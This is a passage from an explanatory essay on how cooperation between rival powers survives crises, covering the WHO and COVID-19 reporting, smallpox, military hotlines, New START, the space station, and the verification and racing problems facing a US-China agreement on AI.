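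Wagner (2026) found in *The Securitization of Science* that the share of China's publications with foreign co-authors fell in every field after 2018, but fell less in militarily useful subjects. The drop was 3 to 6 percentage points in subjects such as computer science, engineering and physics, and 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and other fields with little military use. She attributes the difference to scientists giving up the partnerships they valued least and putting up with political trouble to keep the rest. Scientists also adapted by using sensitive terms less often in the titles and abstracts of Chinese computer science papers.

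These results are more consistent than they appear. Wagner counts partners from all countries, so her figures would not change if a Chinese computer scientist replaced an American co-author with a British one. Her totals also imply that China's internationally co-authored papers increased from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025, and that their share fell because purely domestic work grew faster.

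### Why governments blamed the WHO

More than 100 countries called for an independent investigation into how the WHO handled the outbreak. About 160 banned foreign travellers against the WHO's advice. A UN Security Council resolution on the pandemic stalled for months because China insisted that it endorse the WHO and the United States refused to let it mention the organization.

Johnson (2020), in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*, argues that none of this was surprising. An international organisation serves many governments that want different things, so whatever it does will anger some of them. If its members have little control over it, they accuse it of being unaccountable, and if they have a lot, powerful members can fight over it. The WHO's members had a lot of control. When Washington suspected that China was manipulating the WHO, it could easily punish the organisation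 because the United States was its largest funder.

An international body like the WHO can be blamed even when it succeeds. Johnson describes a "prevention paradox" in which people see the burden of precautions that worked but not the deaths they prevented. The WHO therefore gets blamed for overreacting when it acts forcefully, as well as for deaths when it acts cautiously.

She also sees the self-fulfilling fear of the repeated game at work: governments that doubt whether others will keep cooperating grab what they can.

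Other organisations came out of the crisis stronger. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra compared the responses of dozens of international organisations in a 2021 article in *Global Policy* and found that those with more capable secretariats were better able to use the pandemic to extend their work. Staff who can draft proposals and move money quickly are useful in an emergency, but the WHO's thousands of staff could not prevent its largest funder from turning against it.

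### The 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations are the nearest thing in public health to the duty to report incidents that some people want for AI. They bind 196 parties, including almost every state, and the current version took effect in 2007. When national officials learn of an urgent health event, they have 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
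- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO can also ask the government concerned about unofficial reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

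On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan published a notice about cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO staff learned of the cases from the notice and a disease-monitoring network, not from a formal notification. They asked Beijing for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January that there were 44 cases.

The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the COVID-19 virus's genome more than a week before China released it. WHO officials complained about the delays in private but praised China in public, because they feared losing the access to information they had. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee then split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January.

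An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020. The panel was at least as critical of the many governments that had been warned by the end of January but did little in February.

The rule's 24 hours start only when officials finish their assessment, so a government can postpone the duty by assessing slowly. There is also no penalty for breaking the rule. Johnson notes that after SARS the WHO tried to write stronger powers into the Regulations, but that China, Russia, India, Brazil and Canada prevented it from gaining real power over governments that didn't comply.

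Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant, and their government told the world. Within days Britain, the United States and many others had banned travellers from southern Africa, which would have taught any government watching that prompt warnings bring punishment.

### New rules without the United States

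The pandemic did lead to reform. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the Regulations, adding a "pandemic emergency" category above the existing alarm and setting up a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The amendments did not add penalties for late notification. They took effect in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them that July.

In May 2025 the members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement. Under its central bargain, countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and drug companies that take part set aside 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the members left the details to an annex, which was due in May 2026 and is still unfinished. Countries can't sign the Agreement until the annex is ready. The fear of 2020 has faded, and the members, having agreed on the principle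 of sharing, are still bargaining over who gets what.

The United States took no part in the final negotiations. Trump first gave notice that it would leave the WHO in July 2020. The required year of notice prevented the exit only because an election fell within it, and Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump restarted the withdrawal on his own first day back, in January 2025. He was still president when the year ran out, and the United States left on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million in unpaid dues.

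By Drezner's test, the pandemic was probably a necessary cause of the US exit from the WHO. Trump has left other international bodies that had nothing to do with disease, and he might have cut the WHO's budget even without COVID-19, but it is harder to imagine him making the organization a major target. The exit also required his election in 2024, nearly five years after the virus appeared.

The WHO still works in a reduced form. It has lost its largest funder, the United States, and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. China promised it $500 million over five years. American scientists and officials may still talk to WHO staff informally, but the US government no longer has a vote in the organisation.

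### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best-known case of great powers cooperating on a disease through years of hostility. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign to the WHO. The United States was then funding work against malaria, and the smallpox campaign struggled for several years. In 1966 the WHO's members narrowly approved a larger budget, and an American, Donald Henderson, took charge. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid for and helped run vaccination in about 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

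The smallpox eradication campaign outlasted the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, partly because neither superpower had smallpox at home. Their leaders did not have to explain mass deaths to angry citizens, and they could spare every dose they sent abroad. Both countries still had a reason to finish the job, because as long as the disease survived anywhere, they had to pay for vaccination and watch for imported cases. The intensified campaign cost only about $300 million.

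The United States and the Soviet Union also had little to gain by cheating on smallpox eradication, because secretly vaccinating fewer people in Ethiopia would not have given either an advantage over the other. They contributed different things, and most of the work took place in other countries under WHO management, where anyone could see whether cases were falling. Their crises in those years were over other issues. During COVID-19, by contrast, great powers quarrelled over the health work itself. People were dying at home, vaccines were scarce, and governments argued about who was to blame.

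Even while it was supplying much of the world's smallpox vaccine, the Soviet Union hid an outbreak of the disease that might have exposed its biological weapons programme. In 1971 smallpox killed three people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had a secret site for testing biological weapons on an island in the same sea, and a former senior Soviet health official later said that a test had caused the outbreak, though others dispute this. The authorities contained the disease but did not report it to the WHO, and Western experts learned the details only in 2002.

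## What wars and political crises did to hotlines, treaties and joint projects

Rival governments have set up hotlines, agreed on rules for their warships, inspected each other's missiles and shared a space station. Some of this cooperation continued through wars, while some stopped within days of a dispute about something else, usually because one government chose to halt it.

### Maritime talks and an unanswered call

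Since 1998, US and Chinese officers have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to review past dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. These meetings can't help stop an encounter in progress.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Beijing responded by cancelling three sets of military talks with the US, including the maritime talks, and stopping talks on climate change and drugs. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military to military talks with China* (2024) describes this as the end of all military channels, though the US and Chinese defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

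The officers met in December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024), and not again until April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The suspension didn't cause the rise, which began earlier, but the officers did not meet during the period when they had most to discuss.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military contacts. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, the two countries' top generals talked in December and senior defence officials in January. Maritime officers did not talk until April.

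The maritime talks have been steadier since then, with two meetings a year according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. One took place in April 2025, when the two countries were raising tariffs on each other above 100%. In 2024 China broke off talks on nuclear weapons, partly over US arms sales to Taiwan, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes, but it continued the maritime meetings. The US approved about $11 billion more in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, and officers from the two countries still met in Hawaii the following May.

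The Chinese and US militaries met again for maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. They agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Both leaders wanted good relations at the time, so these talks are weak evidence that such contacts would survive a crisis.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, soon asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008, but Beijing refused the call, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, but Austin did not speak at length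 with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024.

Some analysts think Chinese leaders dislike hotlines because the hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. If so, the leaders see the risk of an accident as a useful deterrent, and better equipment would not make them answer calls.

### Two Cold War arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect the Soviet embassy in Washington's telegrams to Moscow. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. They chose teleprinters over telephones because a written message is harder to misunderstand.

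US and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

The hotline kept working through later crises, but it didn't always help. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered a lie. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each government at least knew it could reach the other. The line stayed in place after the Soviet Union collapsed, but in November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said it was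 not in use.

In the 1960s, US and Soviet naval ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, sometimes causing collisions. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep their distance, avoid simulating attacks on each other's ships and use agreed signals. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints.

In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet vessels shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The agreement remained in use after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other factors, such as a more experienced Soviet navy, could also have reduced them.

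The rules have not always held since. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about 10 metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic.

### How New START came apart

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each from 2018 and allowed 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors typically chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

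The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the war in Ukraine made the pause permanent. Washington wanted to restart inspections in 2022, after Russia had invaded, but Moscow refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions would stop Russian inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while NATO was openly seeking Russia's defeat, according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*. Russia stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States then held back its own. Moscow said it would still respect the treaty's limits and would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

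Russia mostly kept to New START's limits. The Federation of American Scientists cites US government reports that found no large-scale breach, though Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. By then, according to an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, the treaty was little more than good-faith promises. Each government could still monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence, but these are much worse than inspectors at counting the warheads on a missile.

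New START expired on 5 February 2026, the date set by its own terms, which allowed only one extension. The war kept the two governments from negotiating a replacement in time. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty, preferably one that included China, but China refused to join.

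Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. No treaty talks followed, and in late September the Kremlin said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

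Although New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed that same day to restore a high-level military dialogue. They had suspended it in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Many American and Russian officials once thought that nuclear weapons were so dangerous that arms control should be kept separate from other disputes. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, now rejects this as "compartmentalization" that lets Washington choose the subjects it cares about and ignore those that matter to Moscow. But the separation was never complete, and the US Senate did not ratify the SALT II nuclear arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

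### A space station and a Mars rover

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, four Americans, two Russians and a German were living on the International Space Station. Neither Russia nor the United States could have run the station alone for long, because Russian engines kept it in orbit and American solar panels supplied most of its electricity.

When the US imposed new sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would save the International Space Station from falling out of orbit if the Americans blocked cooperation. But engineers from both countries kept working together, and in March a Russian capsule brought an American astronaut home as planned. In July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that the Russian and American sections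 of the station would both still have someone to run them if one country's spacecraft could not fly. Russia said that same month that it would leave after 2024, but later committed to staying until 2028.

The European Space Agency, by contrast, pulled out of another joint project, a Mars mission with Russia. The rover it had built was due to launch in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. The agency suspended the cooperation in March of that year and ended it in July. It then had to find a new rocket and build a new lander, and it now aims to launch in 2028.

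The European agency was also a partner in the space station and kept working with Roscosmos there. It could put a rover in storage, but the station's crew needed both sections to keep running.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia more gradually. Its member states let the agreement run until November 2024, when its expiry shut out several hundred scientists at Russian institutions. They kept a separate agreement with an international physics institute near Moscow. CERN could run its experiments without the Russian teams but had to replace some of their equipment and expertise.

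### Three explanations

The table sets out the main cases.

| Arrangement | Shock | What stopped | What continued | For how long | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China maritime talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | All meetings | Some contact between ministers | Stopped for 20 months | Beijing could punish Washington at little cost |
| US–China defence ministers' calls | Balloon shootdown, 2023 | Calls between the ministers | Contact between diplomats | Stopped for 14 months | Refusing showed anger and cost Beijing little |
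| Moscow–Washington hotline | Middle East wars; Afghanistan | Nothing | Messages and hourly tests | Through the Cold War | Both feared a nuclear war by mistake |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | 1973 war; Afghanistan; airliner shootdown | Nothing for long | Rules and reviews of complaints | Through the Cold War | Both navies wanted fewer collisions |
| New START | COVID-19; war in Ukraine | Inspections, then data | The limits, roughly | Limits lasted until expiry in 2026 | Moscow could withhold access and still keep the limits |
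| Space station | War in Ukraine | Little of the daily work | Joint operations and shared flights | Since 2022 | Crews needed both sections |
| European–Russian Mars rover | War in Ukraine | The whole joint mission | Nothing | Permanently | Europe could afford to wait |

**Mutual physical dependence** explains well why cooperation on the station survived. But the Europeans also depended on Russia for the rover and still ended that partnership, so dependence seems to protect a project best when stopping would do immediate harm. Governments can also exploit dependence. Before the war, the European Union bought more than 40% of its imported gas from Russia, which had few other customers for gas from the same fields. Moscow still cut deliveries sharply in 2022 to put pressure on European governments.

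**Low political visibility** seems to have helped the Incidents at Sea agreement, since naval officers could handle complaints without involving their leaders. But the US–China maritime talks were just as obscure, and Beijing publicly cancelled them. The space station survived although it is one of the world's most famous joint projects. Obscurity may protect a channel from politicians seeking publicity, but it does little once a government is looking for meetings to cancel.

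The remaining explanation is that governments stop the kinds of cooperation they can end to penalize the other side with little harm to themselves. This fits both US–China cases and the New START inspections. Canceling a meeting or keeping inspectors out causes no immediate disaster, but the other government notices at once. Closing the nuclear hotline, by contrast, would endanger the government that closed it.

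Once a government has suspended a channel, it is easy to decide that it had little to lose by doing so, which risks circular reasoning. The Incidents at Sea agreement is a useful check. Washington could have cancelled the yearly meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan with almost no immediate harm to itself, yet it kept the agreement going while it restricted grain sales and boycotted the Moscow Olympics.

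A penalty also has to hurt the other side more than it hurts the government imposing it. The US and Soviet navies both wanted to avoid collisions, so cancelling their meetings would have punished both. The United States wanted the maritime talks more than China did, and American officials spent more than a year publicly warning about the danger of not having them. The warnings were reasonable, but Beijing could also tell from them that the penalty was working.

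The rover doesn't fit this pattern. Ending the mission was expensive for the Europeans, who had already built their part, but they did it because they were under strong pressure to break with Russia.

### What larger samples show

These cases can't show how often cooperation survives a crisis, because they were chosen for their variety and all of them are fairly well known. Historians write about the hotline because it lasted, and newspapers covered the end of New START because it was alarming. Neither would write about a technical committee that quietly stopped meeting, or one that met every year without trouble.

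In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) criticises earlier scholars for studying surviving organisations more than defunct ones. She finds that 216 of the 561 international organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2006, or nearly two-fifths, no longer exist. Wars, depressions and other outside shocks were a leading cause.

International security organisations were more than twice as likely to cease to exist as technical ones, such as those for standards, weather or post. During the years around the Second World War, 38% of non-technical organisations ceased to exist, against 16% of technical ones. Technical organisations did slightly worse in the Great Depression, when 29% ceased to exist, against 24% of the others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that they ran out of money, so a technical body may be fairly safe from a diplomatic quarrel but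 still vulnerable to a budget cut.

Newer organisations and those with few members were also less likely to survive. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ceased to exist, about twice the overall rate. So did 40% of organisations with fewer than ten members, compared with 15% of those with more than twenty.

Her case studies help explain the numbers. The International Bureau of Education survived the Second World War. It couldn't hold its annual conference, so its staff sent more than 600,000 books to prisoners of war and issued postage stamps to pay for them. The commission that ran shipping on the Danube had been useful enough to last since 1856, but Nazi Germany declared it dissolved in 1940, noting that the Allies would lose a valuable source of information. The similar commission for the Rhine still exists because the western Allies controlled that river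 after the war.

The International Copyright Organization lasted only from 1952 to 1971, even though its subject was technical. Poor countries wanted cheaper access to foreign books, rich countries wanted to protect their publishers, and the organisation could not satisfy both. Organisations that do technical work are more likely to survive on average, but not when their members disagree about who should pay.

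Members can also leave an organisation that survives. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. Governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Withdrawals tend to cluster during geopolitical upheaval. Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies around 1950, including the World Health Organization. The Soviet Union rejoined the WHO only a few years before proposing the smallpox campaign.

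About half of the governments that leave an international organization later return, but it can take many years. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, under Ronald Reagan and came back in 2003, nearly twenty years later. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave once more at the end of 2026.

When one country leaves an international organisation, others don't usually follow, although they are more likely to if the country is powerful. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. They may have followed Britain's example or shared its complaints. Losing a member rarely ends an organisation, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the risk rises when a founding member leaves.

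Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's death rates understate how often cooperation stops, because an organisation can continue to exist without doing much. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning properly. The rest were dead or what she called zombies, which carry on without making much progress towards their goals.

The studies by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cover only formal organisations with at least three member states and a permanent staff. They therefore exclude the hotline, the maritime talks, New START and the US–China incident channel for AI. The network of AI institutes has enough members, but it is not a formal treaty organisation either. Younger and smaller organisations had higher death rates, and the network is only a few years old and has ten members.

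## Why AI's dual use and the race for a lead make cooperation harder

A frontier model is a set of computer files, and an outsider can't tell from them whether the model's owner plans to use it for civilian or military purposes. By contrast, satellites could photograph the missile silos that early US–Soviet arms treaties limited, and sailors could see whether another navy was keeping its distance.

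### Why some weapons are easier to limit

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have agreed to limit warships but not modern drones. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference by two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has few uses, and governments keep it at separate, guarded sites. An inspector at a reactor therefore learns little about the country's tanks, but one at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and products.

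| | Few uses | Many uses in the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreement possible with little inspection: warships, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with close inspection: nuclear material | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, modern drones, AI |

When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, governments need close inspection to catch cheating. But if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because any inspection thorough enough to be useful is too dangerous to accept.

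They checked this against 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, counting some twice because they changed over time. Five were in the dead zone, and states clearly reached an agreement on only one of those, biological weapons. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

The best evidence comes from cases where the technology changed but the rivals were the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space rockets too, since these shared boosters and launch sites with the missiles, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets still stood on well-known open pads, so Washington stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

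Early satellites did one job each, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations explain part of this, but the first talks were already stuck in June 1979, when the two governments signed a treaty on missiles.

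Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is less reliable than their account of the past because they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI often works this way. AI also has one very visible part, the training of frontier models, which takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) therefore places the visibility of frontier computing somewhere between that of missile silos and biotechnology.

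Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone agree to limit how a technology is used rather than who may have it. A promise not to attack hospitals with AI would require no inspection of anyone's models. But the victim would learn of a violation only after the damage, and might not know who caused it.

### How much a government has to reveal

Two rivals who build up their forces at the same rate end up about as secure as before, but poorer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why they don't agree to stop. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but the inspectors would also see things that could help their own country win a war.

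An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

In simplified notation, cheating doesn't pay if

δ[p + (1 − p)q]V ≥ δpG − k

where δ is again the weight a government puts on the next round. The other letters mean:

- p is the chance that secret work produces the forbidden weapon in a given round.
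- q is the chance that monitors detect the work if it hasn't yet succeeded.
- V is what the agreement saves the two sides together, which limits how much either can offer the other for complying.
- G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the secret work.

With the invented values δ = 0.9, V = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, monitors need a 10% chance of catching secret work in each round if p is 0.1, 31% if p is 0.2 and 56% if p is 0.3. If the monitored state can't safely allow more than a 40% chance, an agreement is possible when p is 0.1 or 0.2 but not when it is 0.3. A breakthrough that made secret AI work pay off faster could therefore destroy an agreement even if neither government had become more hostile.

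Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after stopping its banned programmes, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover Britain's weaknesses. But the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

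The risk of letting a rival government inspect an AI model depends on what the inspectors need to see. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most dangerous thing to share. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a full inspection would effectively give it away. That risk doesn't arise when a company has already published its weights, as several Chinese companies do. American officials have tested DeepSeek's models without Beijing's permission. Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American models, because their makers keep the weights secret.

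Data centres are easier to find but hard to inspect safely. Daley imagines a US–China agreement to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From the answers, monitors could also work out how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

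Test results reveal less than weights, but some are sensitive. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of control system also reveals that such systems are vulnerable. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards shows others how to do it. Even from a reassuring result, a rival can learn what the model can't yet do. Rivals can share some technical work more safely if the results are less specific or cover less sensitive subjects.

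New technology could allow more verification with less disclosure. For example, a chip might prove that it had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing what it computed. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier article by Vaynman, warns that better monitoring may also improve espionage. Daley applies this to AI. An analyst with a good AI model could combine harmless-looking chip reports with power use, job advertisements and satellite pictures, and infer a company's development schedule. A government that expects this will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access.

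Technology also can't determine how much certainty is enough. Early in 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. Both were political judgements about how much risk to accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat any gap in monitoring as proof that the agreement was worthless.

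### Working only with allies

Countries could get around this problem by sharing secrets only with allies. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. Allies don't expect to fight each other, so a leak between them does less harm. A joint project could also guard its models better than many separate companies could, and other countries might consider it more legitimate than a project run by a single government or firm.

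The allies could also use access to advanced chips as a bargaining tool. Many steps in making these chips depend on between one and three companies, according to Belfield, whereas each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Countries that wanted the chips would have to regulate frontier AI and accept checks. The plan eventually includes agreements with adversaries, after the allies would have tested their methods on each other.

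This is a good reason to start with allies, but not to cooperate only with them. An allied project can't provide warning of an accident in a Chinese laboratory. If it made the allies much stronger, Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to win the race and speed up its own work. The chip supply also becomes less useful for bargaining the less China depends on it. Allies aren't completely reliable either, as Italy found when it asked its neighbours for masks in March 2020.

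### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index. It found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps that ranged from four to 14 months.

That estimate predates the Chinese models of 2026, which seem to be closer. Since January, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a newer comparison by Epoch AI. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though this isn't a direct comparison of the two countries. NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute studied cyber tasks, so the gap may be different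 for other tasks.

In April 2026, the US government's testing centre put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind American models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed every American model except the two newest in one ranking, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that China had caught up.

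China probably hasn't caught up yet. Kimi K3 was one release, two American models still beat it, and the next American release could widen the gap again. A country can also get close by copying without being able to take the lead, and DW mentions accusations that Chinese firms have stolen American intellectual property. Still, an American official who thought in April that the United States had eight months to spare would have had good reason to doubt it in July.

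### What governments think they could win

A lead of a few months matters much more if the winner can keep it. *Against racing to AGI* says supporters of a race have to believe that AI could soon match people in every kind of thinking, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who this is, and that the rival is racing too. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

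People in Washington who hold these beliefs have a reasonable case that safety talks are a trap. The United States has more to lose from a slowdown because it is ahead. American companies face courts, journalists and employees who would expose a broken promise, while a Chinese violation might stay secret. China could also gain without cheating, because Washington might hold back during long negotiations while Chinese companies caught up.

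This is a strong objection to an agreement that limits training, especially one that nobody can check, but a much weaker one to exchanging warnings, which doesn't require either side to slow down. American officials can also discuss accidents without describing how their best models work. They would have to resist pressure to delay other decisions for the sake of the talks, but whether to delay is up to them.

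Suspicious officials in Beijing can make almost the same argument in reverse. They can say that a joint limit would keep China in second place, since the country proposing the rules is ahead and is denying its rival the best chips. After the first AI talks in May 2024, China complained in its official account about American restrictions on its AI. Belfield's plan to give chips only to countries that accept the rules would seem to confirm the officials' suspicion, as would the new chip restriction that took effect during the November 2026 summit.

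China has had this suspicion about arms control before. In 1963 it called the partial nuclear test ban a fraud by countries that already had the bomb, and the next year it tested its own. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, when it was already a recognised nuclear power. Beijing's suspicion is fair when rules would preserve another country's lead, but warnings about accidents don't do that. It is hard to know how many Chinese leaders see safety talks as a trap, because they rarely argue about such things in public.

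### A model of the decision to cheat

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simple model of whether an AI agreement between two powers would hold. They propose building a secure processor into AI chips. The processor could prove how the chips had been used, or stop them from doing forbidden work.

Both countries get 1 if they keep the agreement. If one secretly breaks it, the other finds out sooner or later and gives up the agreement too, which starts an unrestrained race. With probability d the race ends in catastrophe and both get 0. Otherwise one country wins and gets U, and the loser gets 0. The country that cheats first has a chance w of winning, so it can expect

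U × (1 − d) × w

and it has no reason to cheat if this is less than 1. Rearranging, the agreement is stable if

w < 1/[U(1 − d)].

Aarne and Petrie give an example with U = 1.5, which makes winning worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and d = 0.1. They base d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement holds unless the first cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. The table adds some shocks to this example.

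| Situation | U | d | Agreement holds if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Winning looks more valuable | 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| A race looks more dangerous | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Both | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

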